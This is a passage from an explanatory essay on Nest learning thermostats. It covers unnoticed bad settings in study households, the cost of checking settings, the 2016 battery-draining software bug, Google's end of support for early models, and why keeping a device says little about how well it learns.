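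After a year, most of this interest had gone. Many people had not looked at the schedule or the energy history for more than six months, and most used the Nest only to change the temperature. When the researchers asked them to look again, people in four of the nine households found that the Nest was not working as they had believed.

One man set his Nest to Away when he left for the weekend. His normal daytime setback was 85°F, but he had never changed the Away temperature from 80°F, so his air conditioning worked harder while he was away than during an ordinary daytime setback. Another man checked his phone after leaving on a Friday, saw that the Nest was in Away mode, and assumed it would stay there, but it cooled the empty house during the weekend. His wife said she might start checking before she went out, then admitted that she probably wouldn't.

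A third household had two Nests. The wife believed the system knew what temperature they liked at different times of day. Her husband then found that one of the thermostats had no schedule, even though its learning was switched on.

These people were comfortable and had no reason to suspect a problem, so they had not complained. Nine households are too few to show how common such problems are, and the researchers did not measure the wasted energy. But the cases show that a poor setting can last for months even when people are happy with their thermostat. The same can happen with an ordinary thermostat. One woman in the diary study forgot to turn the heat up from 64°F to her usual 70°F when she got home, and realised only after her husband had remarked on the cold two days in a row.

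Not checking the settings can be sensible. Suppose a bad setting appears at a random time during the year and wastes $4 a month until somebody finds it. With one check a year, it lasts six months on average and costs $24. With monthly checks, it lasts about two weeks and costs $2. The 11 extra checks might take five minutes each, so the owner saves $22 for 55 minutes' work. But if a bad setting appears only once every five years, the same work saves an average of $4.40 a year, and many people would rather not bother.

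It would therefore help if the thermostat prompted people when a check was likely to be worthwhile. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi suggest prompting them when the screen lights up as they walk past, or asking them to choose between their current schedule and a more efficient one. ThermoCoach's emailed schedules were an early version of the second idea. Another suggestion is to let schedules expire after a while. That would catch settings nobody had thought about for a year, but would create work for people whose schedules still suited them.

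### When the thermostat or the app stops working

Trust also depends on whether the device works at all. In January 2016, the *New York Times* writer Nick Bilton and his wife woke at 4 a.m. to a crying baby. Bilton had set their Nest to 70°F overnight, but the baby's room was 64°F and the thermostat was off, according to his account in NDTV's *Nest Thermostat Glitch Leaves Users in the Cold*.

A software update in December caused a fault that drained the Nest thermostat's battery. In most cases the problem appeared only after two weeks. 9to5Google's *Nest software bug shuts down smart thermostats for many customers* (2016) reports that the fault affected all three generations of the Nest, and that the company said it had fixed it for 99.5% of users. Nest did not disclose how many people were affected, Fine Homebuilding (2016) notes. IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* reports that some owners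 went back to their old thermostats.

Bilton had told his Nest exactly what temperature he wanted, so better learning would not have kept the baby warm. If he had replaced the thermostat, a survey might have counted him as someone who gave up on a learning device, although the learning was not at fault. Someone who has woken up in a cold house may also be less patient with later mistakes, including the small ones a learning device has to make while it works out a schedule.

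Owners of early Nests lost features for a different reason. On October 25, 2025, Google ended support for the first- and second-generation models, including a European version released in 2014, and removed them from its apps. According to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, people can still use the controls on the thermostat itself, but they can no longer check or change it from a phone or receive notifications, and it gets no more software or security updates. Which?, the British consumer organisation, reported that Google said the early hardware had made these models increasingly difficult to update. Google offered eligible owners in the US and Canada a discount on the newest model.

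This withdrawal made the thermostats' mistakes harder to correct, though it had nothing to do with how well they had learned. Owners who used to fix a flawed schedule in the app now have to do it on the thermostat itself. A volunteer project called No Longer Evil connects the thermostats to a different server, which restores much of what owners lost. Cadenas (2026) warns in *Your Nest Gadgets Can Still Be Useful Even After Google Ends Support* that the software is experimental. Its developer advises against installing it on any thermostat that a home depends on for heating or cooling.

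Owners of newer Nests face a smaller change. Google will shut down the Nest app on January 25, 2027 and require people to use Google Home instead, according to Slashdot's *Google Is Finally Retiring the Nest App Early Next Year* (2026). The smart-home user who could see the thermostat's history in the Nest app but not in Google Home would lose a way to work out what had happened, unless Google adds the history there.

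### Why keeping the device proves little

People can also keep a learning thermostat for reasons unrelated to its learning. Suppose 200 households have learning thermostats, and half of the thermostats have learned their household's preferences well. After a year, 95 of those 100 are still in use. So are 85 of the other 100, because their owners like the phone app or don't want to install a replacement. Of the 180 thermostats still in use, 95 have learned well. Knowing that a household kept its thermostat therefore raises the chance that the thermostat has learned well only from 50% to about 53%.

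Removal is stronger evidence in this example, because the thermostat had learned well in only 5 of the 20 households that removed it. But to judge its software by removals, a manufacturer would first have to exclude people who moved house or had a faulty battery.

In the wearables study, seven participants were still using a device at the end, but only two because they found it useful. One wore an activity tracker out of habit and no longer looked at the data. The other four were curious about their data or hoped it would become useful later.

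Leaving the learning switched on is similarly weak evidence, particularly if it was on by default. The couple with two Nests had left it on in both, including the one that had no schedule. An owner's decision to keep the learned schedule just after reading it is much better evidence, because someone who disliked it would probably have changed it.
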